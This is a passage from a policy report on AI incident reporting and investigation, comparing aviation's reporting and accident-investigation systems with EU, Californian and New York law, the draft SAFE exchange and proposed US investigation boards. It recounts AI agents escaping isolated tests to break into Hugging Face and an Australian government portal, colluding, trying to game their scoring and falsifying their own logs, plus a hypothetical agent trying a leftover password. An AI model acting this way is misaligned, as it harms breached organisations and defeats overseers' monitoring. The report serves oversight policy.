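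Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting systems. Their comparison is therefore a good guide to how such systems are built, but it can't establish how much any one design choice reduces accidents, because it includes no industries where similar systems failed.

### Proposals before SAFE

Several proposals have followed parts of this pattern. Wei and Heim cite Shrishak's 2023 proposal for a voluntary information-sharing system like the FAA's. They would pair it with a separate channel for citizens' complaints, which could lead to audits. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, started a scheme through which organisations exchange anonymised data about incidents involving their AI systems. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued in *AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the government lacked a central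 picture of AI incidents. It recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended reporting for a different purpose. Reports of harm would show governments where existing regulators could act and where they needed new powers. That is a sensible use of reports, but a developer that expects its report to reach an enforcement agency will have a lawyer help write it.

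The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, warned in a May 2026 brief against confusing incident reporting with information sharing. It described information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers in advance of any particular event, whereas an incident report follows a defined event. The forum argued that combining the two could make rules hard to enforce and damage the trust that sharing depends on. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping regulators away from what they tell each other, but Wei and Heim reached much the same conclusion from the record of other industries.

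### What the law requires

Wei and Heim report that by November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring that incidents involving general-purpose AI be reported. China's rules concern illegal content. The EU and California laws are closer to aviation's mandatory reporting systems, but they cover far fewer events.

Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, applies to companies that sell AI systems for certain high-risk uses, such as medical devices or hiring. They must report any "serious incident" to a national regulator. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days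 to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little effect before those dates.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The article has applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach it.

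California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
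- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until somebody got hurt. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because the state could do the most about a stolen model before anyone used it.

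New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version defined incidents in terms of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, including its gap, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

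In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident but doesn't oblige anyone to report one. Reporters state whether the AI system directly caused the harm or contributed to it, whether people misused it or relied on it too much, and which groups suffered. Under the European Commission's draft template, companies report less at first. They describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause for a later report. This suits a company with a two-day deadline, while the OECD's approach would produce better data for comparing incidents across countries. Even simple fields can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from the fault.

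### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

None of these laws gives a company a reason to report a near miss that it could keep quiet. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect such reports. Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first draft came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

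SAFE deals with security incidents involving AI agents. Members would have to report an agent that enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authority to. They would also report certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. The scheme would not cover a chatbot that gave somebody dangerous medical advice. After an incident, members would have to keep the agent's instructions and records of its actions and permissions.

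The draft sets a deadline for each step:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where this is appropriate and security, legal and investigative constraints allow.
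- It says what it has done to fix the problem within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across many reports and recommend ways to prevent them. It might publish tests, detection rules and sample configurations that other organisations could use directly. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

The Linux Foundation and Nvidia both present NASA's system as the model, but the draft mixes it with accident investigation. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, which experts could examine after an accident. Accident investigators use flight recorders, while NASA's analysts work mainly from what a pilot tells them. The draft's preliminary report after 30 days also resembles the Annex 13 timetable for investigators more than anything NASA does with a pilot's report. A company that sends SAFE a confidential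 account of its mistake might therefore have to publish the facts a month later.

The two schemes also treat intent differently. NASA's waiver protects a pilot only if her mistake was inadvertent. Under the SAFE draft, a company must report even an honest mistake, such as believing that its agent was working in a simulation. This is a good rule for collecting information, since the companies most in need of a warning may be those that wrongly believe their tests are isolated. But the draft offers no formal safe harbour in return. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. Cybersecurity firms do regularly exchange information about attackers, but they are usually reporting what a criminal did rather than their own mistakes.

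In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance then had more than 100 members, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. At a conference in Prague in October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked whether members would really share information with rivals. He acknowledged that market pressures would always make some companies hesitate, but pointed to the hundreds waiting to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). That queue is weak evidence that members will share information, because a company risks much less by joining an alliance than by reporting its own incidents to it.

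| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Near misses | Protection from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Aviation staff | NASA | Within 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Yes | Yes, for inadvertent violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No | None for the developer |
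| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulators | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | None for the provider |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only some cases of deception by a model | None for the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State AI office | 72 hours | As in California | None for the developer |
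| SAFE (draft) | Members | SAFE and affected organisations | Four business days for the first report | Some | None |
| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts it | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not specified |

### A pilot's criticism of SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official with a commercial pilot's licence, once used NASA's reporting system. Another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he flew through a corner of restricted airspace that he thought he had permission to enter. He reported it because NASA was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he argues that SAFE has no equivalent body, because companies would report to a system built around companies.

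The draft promises independent governance and says no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. This addresses the risk that Nvidia would use SAFE against a rival, but it works less well against interests the members share. Most members sell or depend on AI products, and few would welcome a finding that a common type of agent is unsafe to sell.

Accascina's title refers to the draft's provision that SAFE may publish findings where this is safe. He asks whether that means safe for the company whose system failed, for the users still exposed, or for researchers trying to understand the fault. He proposes keeping the reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions reviewed by someone other than the reporting company. NASA does roughly this, and pilots who have never filed a report can read its newsletter. If SAFE's lessons stayed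 among its members, people running downloaded open-weight models would keep making mistakes the members already knew how to avoid.

He also wants institutions such as the OECD to be involved from the beginning in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, without access to confidential reports. He fears that the founding companies' categories would be hard to change by the end of a pilot phase. Bringing in more organisations would slow the drafting, but four of the companies whose reports matter most have not joined anyway. Some of them might trust a public body more than an alliance that Nvidia started.

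In the comments, a reader named Justin Flores raised the more awkward problem that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything, but nobody outside an AI developer can watch its agents in the same way. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record. It would, but that doesn't explain why a company would record its own failures there.

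The problem would remain even if a government offered companies the kind of waiver that pilots get. Let p be the chance that somebody else discovers the incident, F the penalty that would follow, and R the cost of reporting in lawyers' time and damage to the company's reputation. If a report removes the penalty, reporting saves the company money only when

p × F > R

Suppose a company can have a $1 million penalty waived by filing a report that costs it $200,000. It gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. A pilot on a controller's radar screen may well think the chance is that high. An AI developer whose own staff are the only people who can read the logs may put it at 2%, which makes the waiver worth $20,000, a tenth of what the report costs. Without a waiver, the developer has even less reason to report, since the report might lead to the penalty.

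A government can encourage reporting in two ways. It can limit what the recipient may publish, so that reporting does less harm to the reporter. It can also make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, for example by giving outside auditors access to the logs that SAFE would make members keep. The second method matters more for AI than it did for aviation, which already had radar to detect incidents. Because the incentive to report depends on the chance of discovery, voluntary reporting is unlikely to work well as a substitute for inspection.

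### One near miss, two systems

Imagine that an engineer at a frontier developer sets up a test in which an agent repairs software, and accidentally leaves an old password in one of the test files. The agent finds the password and tries it on a supplier's server, to look for a missing program. The login fails because the password has expired. The engineer finds the attempt in the logs on Monday 1 March 2027.

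Under a system copied from aviation, she would have 10 days to send a report to a public body that does not regulate AI. An analyst would phone her, learn that the company's standard setup copies old passwords into every test, and remove her name and her employer's from the record. The body could then warn every developer to search its test files for passwords. If a regulator later found out about the login attempt another way, the receipt for her report would protect her from a penalty because she had made an honest mistake, but not if she had switched off a network filter to finish the test before a deadline.

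Probably nobody has to report anything under the laws that will be in force that day. Nobody has died or been injured, and no catastrophic risk has materialised, so three of the four Californian definitions don't apply. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer, but this agent's attempt was plainly visible in the logs. New York uses the same definitions. In the EU, the attempt is not a serious incident because it led to none of the listed harms.

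The law would be harder to apply if the agent had deleted the record of its login attempt from the logs and the engineer had found a backup copy. The developer would have to decide whether the agent meant to get around monitoring and whether the deletion showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer's lawyers could argue in good faith that the agent was tidying up its files and that this showed neither. If the developer then decided against reporting, the state might never learn that there had been a question.

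If the developer belonged to SAFE and the draft had taken effect, it would probably have to report the login as a near miss. It would warn the supplier as soon as possible. Counting from the Monday, its first report would be due on Friday 5 March, a public report, if appropriate, by 31 March, and an account of the repairs by 30 May. The engineer would take part only if her employer gave her a role. The supplier would have a written admission that the developer's agent had tried to enter its server.

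### Who needs the protection

NASA's waiver protects a person from losing a licence, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their employers hold the logs, pay the fines and get sued. Critics can fairly object that copying the waiver directly for AI would either protect nobody or give a large company protection meant for pilots.

Aviation has a version of no-blame reporting for companies. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline or manufacturer that finds its own violation can usually avoid a fine if it reports the violation promptly and before the FAA learns of it elsewhere. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the company must stop it at once and make a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. An AI regulator could offer developers the same terms. These would be less generous than immunity, because a developer that kept making the same mistake would not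 have made a lasting fix and could still be fined.

Individuals would still need protection from their employers, like the protection European law gives the baggage loader who dents an aircraft door. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This helps an engineer who wants to accuse her company much more than one who wants to explain that she left a password in a file, though other companies could learn most from the second kind of report. A system for such reports would have to stop employers from punishing the people who make them and from using confidentiality agreements to prevent them.

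### Removing names when there are few companies

NASA receives thousands of reports a month, so an account of a misread chart, with identifying details removed, could have come from almost any pilot. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If only two of them run thousands of agents together in one test, a reader of a report on such a test can guess the company correctly half the time, and rivals, who know more, would guess correctly more often.

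Removing more details would hide the company, but a warning that "an agent misused a credential" would teach an engineer nothing. The body could instead publish a test based on the incident. SAFE's draft already describes reusable tests and detection rules, and a developer could run a test for leftover passwords without knowing whose agent had found one. The body could also wait until it had several similar reports and describe them together, although other companies would keep making the mistake in the meantime.

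The pool of reporters also includes the banks, hospitals and software firms that run agents built on frontier developers' models, and they will see many of the failures first. When developers file their own reports, however, the system's designers should assume that competitors will guess the source. Developers would then need legal limits on how regulators and courts may use a report, because their identity would not stay secret.

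### Where protection should stop

People who have just read about an AI company's agents breaking into somebody else's computers may not want to offer that company immunity. Flores thought immunity would be hard to sell to lawmakers and voters. It also creates a real danger that a developer would cut corners and file a report after each accident to avoid punishment.

Aviation's limits would exclude much of this, since NASA's waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. The FAA can still find a violation from evidence other than the report. An AI law could likewise bar a regulator from using the report while letting it act on logs, witnesses and the victim's complaint. The law need not affect a victim's right to compensation.

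These limits are harder to apply to a company than to a pilot. An engineer may honestly overlook a password because a manager cut the time for checking to meet a release date the chief executive had announced. The company was then arguably reckless, even though no single person was. Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX were somewhat like this. A workable rule might protect the engineer fully, but protect the company only if its senior staff had not knowingly accepted the risk. A regulator would need internal documents to establish that, so it could not protect the company automatically when the report arrived.

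### Deciding what to count

Sidhu and colleagues found that official definitions of an AI incident mostly require actual harm, while several databases also include events that nearly caused it. They treat the boundary between the two as an open problem. A critic might say that if companies can't tell what they must report, it is too early to require reports or to protect the companies that make them.

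Aviation hasn't fully settled its own definitions. After the Washington collision, investigators' estimates of how many aircraft had come close to each other depended on the distance they counted as close. Europe's mandatory system avoids part of this problem by listing specific events that staff must report. SAFE's draft similarly lists things an agent might do to another organisation's systems. An engineer can much more easily check whether an agent tried to enter somebody else's server than decide whether it "materially increased catastrophic risk". As in aviation, staff would still need a voluntary channel to report incidents the list misses.

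Counting incidents is a separate difficulty. Suppose an update makes a medical chatbot give 2,000 patients the wrong dose of the same drug. One country's regulator might record a single incident, because there was one fault, while another's might record 2,000. Comparing their totals would make the second country's AI look far more dangerous. Regulators could avoid this by giving the fault a reference number and each patient's case its own number, linked to the fault's.

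## Who should investigate serious AI incidents

A government can learn from an incident report that an AI agent broke into somebody's computers, but someone still has to find out why. Public agencies with legal powers investigate plane crashes, while AI incidents have mostly been investigated by the company that was running the agent. Two cases from 2026, both involving OpenAI, are a good test of how well these company investigations work.

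### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

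OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May the models had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that agents compromised an internal system in early July, which led to an outage.

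OpenAI investigated the breach itself and also invited three outside researchers. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms. The researchers arrived on 29 July for a planned two days. They asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days there. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running AI models and used about $400,000 worth.

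The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a program would score their test.

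### What the outside researchers could not examine

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

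The scope is a bigger problem than the redactions. It covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers therefore could not establish why OpenAI's response to the warning in May did not prevent the July breach. If the FAA could have limited the NTSB to the last few weeks before the Washington collision, the board could have described the crew's mistakes but would have missed years of rejected proposals to move the helicopter route.

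Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their data omitted a small part of the agents' activity, and they could not explain why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, and they said these agents were often unreliable.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and the researchers acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They stood by their conclusions but said this concern had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator that can enter without an invitation doesn't have to consider how its report might affect future access.

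A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted a neutral investigator to have the NTSB's level of access and control over its own report, and wanted a law to require this after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not agree to it. The criticism is fair, but the voluntary arrangement had one advantage, which was speed. The researchers were at OpenAI nine days after it connected the attack to its agents, and a government agency without existing staff and powers could not have matched that.

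### The Australian portal

The second case received less outside scrutiny, and disclosure took much longer. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly on 23 September.

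OpenAI sent its email between 10 and 40 days after discovering the breach, depending on when in August it found out, and at least 72 days after the breach itself. A company may need time to confirm what its agents did, but it can send a short warning first and correct it later.

A delay like this can also lead to the loss of evidence. Suppose a government website deletes its access records after 60 days. If agents broke in on 30 June, the records of the break-in would be deleted on 29 August, and a warning on 10 September would come too late for the government to check the company's account against them.

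### Both cases beside an air accident

Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashes must quickly notify the other states concerned, protect the evidence and investigate. The table compares this with what happened in the two AI cases.

| Step | Air accident | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Prompt notice to the other states concerned | The victim disclosed the attack first | OpenAI emailed the government at least 10 days after discovering the breach |
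| Investigator | Public authority independent of the regulator | OpenAI, with three invited researchers | OpenAI sent the government its own findings |
| Evidence | The investigating state must protect it | OpenAI held the transcripts and supplied them to the researchers | OpenAI held its agents' records |
| First report | To the other states within 30 days | Published 44 days after the attack ended | Public confirmation at least 85 days after the breach |
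| Relation to enforcement | Separate from any finding of liability | No legal separation | No legal separation |

The Hugging Face reports were not especially slow by aviation's standards, but Hugging Face lacked an investigator who could choose the questions, demand the evidence and publish without the company's consent.

Australia also lacked a right to prompt notice. The AI incident laws in California and the European Union require developers to report to officials in those jurisdictions, so a developer could comply with them and still leave a foreign government uninformed. For a duty to notify other governments to work, each country would need to name an office to receive the warning, since a message sent to a general inbox might sit unread.

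### The board that Washington disbanded

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's order for boards to review significant breaches. The Department of Homeland Security set up the resulting Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. Its members were government officials and private security experts who served part-time, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

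A board without legal powers can sometimes produce a critical report if the company cooperates. In 2024 the board concluded that avoidable errors at Microsoft, which had cooperated with it, had allowed Chinese hackers to read American officials' email. But cooperation is easier to get from a company that has been attacked than from one whose own AI agents carried out the attack.

*The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held that January on the board's "expectations, outcomes, and enduring questions". Congress never gave the board a permanent basis in law, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An administration can end a body without that legal basis whenever its work becomes inconvenient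 or its budget seems unnecessary.

Its membership would also be a poor model for AI. Private experts brought useful knowledge, but some worked for competitors of the companies they might review. Few people understand how frontier models are trained, and many of them work for the handful of companies that an AI board would investigate. Such a board would therefore need its own full-time staff.

### Two bills for a new board

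Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts, and coordinate with the secretary of commerce.

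Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and investigate hacks by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure. It could also examine near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Including federal oversight matters because a board that could criticise only companies would have to ignore a regulator that had seen the danger and done nothing.

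The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised channel for organisations and individuals to report near misses. The engineer who left an old password in a test file could use the channel herself, whereas SAFE would rely on her employer to report.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, proposed a second bill on 18 November. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of significant cyber incidents affecting American organisations and recommend ways to prevent more. The board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. It would have no regulatory or enforcement power, according to Infosecurity Magazine's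 *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill would also set rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that a majority of the board would have to vote to open each investigation, under published selection criteria. Neither account of the bill mentions a subpoena power. Without one, the board, much like METR, could be limited to seeing what a company agreed to show it.

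Putting the board inside CISA would save money and give it experienced colleagues, but CISA's own advice or inaction might have contributed to an incident the board was investigating. Markey's board would be more independent, although a president could still weaken it by leaving seats empty.

The bills would also treat the two OpenAI incidents differently. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the ROOT CAUSE board could probably review that breach if its members considered it significant. Markey's board might first have to decide whether Hugging Face supports critical infrastructure. The Australian portal is neither an American federal system nor an American organisation, so both boards might lack a clear mandate to investigate what an American company's agents did there. Congress could fix this by basing the boards' jurisdiction on where the developer is as well as on who was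 harmed.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December. If Markey's bill lapses with the current Congress, he will be able to reintroduce it in a Senate that his party controls. Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Whether investigators can learn why a model acted

A flight recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, which don't depend on what the pilots believed or wanted others to believe. AI developers can keep similar records of each command an agent runs. They may also have the agent's "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. This looks like a direct record of the agent's reasons, which accident investigators have never had for a pilot.

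Investigators should treat this text more cautiously than a flight recording, because the model under investigation wrote it, and the text may leave out something that affected the model's behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also looked for ways to alter their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator would therefore want a second record, stored where the agents could not reach it.

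Even genuine text can be hard to interpret. The researchers first thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the published report might have contained the mistake.

AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators, because a developer can restart the same model many times with one condition changed, while a crash can't be repeated. For example, many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. To test whether this contributed, investigators could give 500 copies of the model a solvable task and another 500 an impossible one. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second tried to leave the test environment, the impossible tasks would be a likely cause.

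This experiment works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, its tools and its instructions. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testing copies one at a time would not reproduce an incident in which hundreds of agents influenced each other. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore cover the model and the environment it ran in, as well as the logs.

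METR has proposed that independent investigators look for root causes. They would ask whether an agent's misbehaviour came from particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

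Investigators can often make useful recommendations before they understand why the model acted as it did. They could use ordinary documents and interviews to find out who at OpenAI saw the warning in May, what they did and who allowed testing to continue. If investigators found that agents could reach the internet from a supposedly isolated test, that would justify stronger barriers whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

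### Trade secrets

Finding the root cause of an incident would require access to the records that developers most want to protect, including those showing how they train their models. OpenAI limited the published METR report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. OpenAI also withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property.

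Secrecy is a good reason to restrict what investigators publish but a weaker one to restrict what they see. OpenAI itself showed outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. An AI board could examine training records on the developer's premises, take away only what it needed and let the company argue for redactions. The board would make the final decision on those redactions, as an aviation investigator does.

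Some details should stay private even if they have no commercial value, since a full account of how agents broke into a company could help someone do it again. The board could publish the organisational causes and send those details only to the people repairing the affected systems. But a developer might label an embarrassing email a security risk to keep it private, so someone on the board's staff would have to read the original.

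### When prosecutors are asking too

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Lawmakers and lawyers were also debating whether the government could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, against companies whose AI agents broke into other people's systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not clearly answer this. Much of the act concerns people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended.

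This uncertainty makes witnesses cautious. Suppose a board asks a security engineer why she did not stop a test after an early warning. An honest answer might help other companies, but it might also help the FTC prove that her employer was careless. Her employer's lawyers will tell her to say as little as possible. A subpoena can make her attend, but under the US Constitution she can refuse to answer if answering could incriminate her.

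Under Markey's bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault. This protects an employee less than it seems to, because someone suing her employer could still quote the board's report unless another rule prevented it, as one does for NTSB reports. Infosecurity Magazine says the board's reviews would not assign liability, but ExecutiveGov says nobody would face liability based on its findings, which would be a much stronger protection.

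Congress could protect what people tell the board without shielding the company from prosecution or lawsuits. The FTC and prosecutors could still demand the original logs and emails and interview witnesses themselves, but they could not use the board's interviews. Victims could still sue. Some people would still fear prosecution and cooperate less with the board, but delaying every criminal case until the board had finished would give companies a reason to prolong the investigation.

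Politicians may make it even harder for people to speak candidly. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies over the hacks, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. After the November election, someone on X suggested "televised trials" of technology executives, and Markey joked in reply about how many subpoenas Democrats would be printing. Congress has every right to question executives in public, but an engineer who expects her words to be read out at a hearing will choose them carefully, even when talking to a board that assigns no blame.

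### Which country should lead

In aviation, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation. That rule is hard to apply if a developer in California runs an agent on servers in Ireland and the agent breaks into a government website in Australia. Ireland could secure the servers but might have little interest in the case. Australia suffered the harm but has no direct power over the developer's staff or records in California. The United States has that power but may want to protect one of its most valuable companies.

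A default rule based on the victim's location would often put the country with the strongest motive to investigate in charge. It would work badly if the same agents attacked systems in 30 countries, since each could open its own inquiry and demand the same records. It could also leave a small country in charge of an investigation it lacked the specialists to carry out.

The developer's country is usually the more practical choice to lead because it can compel the developer to hand over evidence. To make its investigation credible, it should give the affected country the rights that an accredited representative has in an aviation investigation, and let that country publish any disagreement. In the Australian case, an American board would lead and Australian specialists would take part from the start.

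Governments could depart from this default by agreement, as they do in aviation. After flight MH17 came down in Ukraine, the Ukrainian government handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The United States could likewise let Australia lead an inquiry into the portal and require OpenAI to cooperate.

For any of this to work, the developer's country would need an investigator with legal powers whom it could send. It would also have to agree to share evidence before an incident happens, because a government that negotiates afterward already knows whether the findings are likely to embarrass its own company.

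## What governments have taken from aviation since 2023

Four countries could investigate the imaginary Cairo crash together because they had accepted the rules long before. Governments have no such rules for AI. They have held four large AI summits since November 2023 and issued several other joint texts, all of them voluntary. The main texts from 2023 to 2025 provide for some testing and a little incident reporting. None mentions aviation or includes a way to certify how well a country regulates its developers.

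### The declarations of 2023 to 2025

The G7 came closest to aviation's reporting systems. In 2023 it adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary list of 11 actions. One is to work towards "reporting of incidents among organizations developing advanced AI systems". This covers security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, so a developer could report a near miss as well as an accident. Developers are also meant to share the information with public authorities "as appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developers. Under the code, such reporting must protect intellectual property. That would help a company keep its trade secrets, but it would not protect an engineer who admitted a mistake, such as leaving a password in a test file.

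Under the same code, developers should test their models at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market", with some help from independent outsiders, but nobody has to approve the results.

That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a broader statement at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". Governments would work on testing tools and build their own expertise. The declaration has no provision on reporting incidents. Ten of the countries and the EU, but not China, also joined leading AI companies in a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

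The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces it along with two related texts. In an annex on safety science, the signatories listed steps they might take together, including "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models. China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. An external evaluation can inform a decision to release a model, but the ministers gave no official the power to make that decision.

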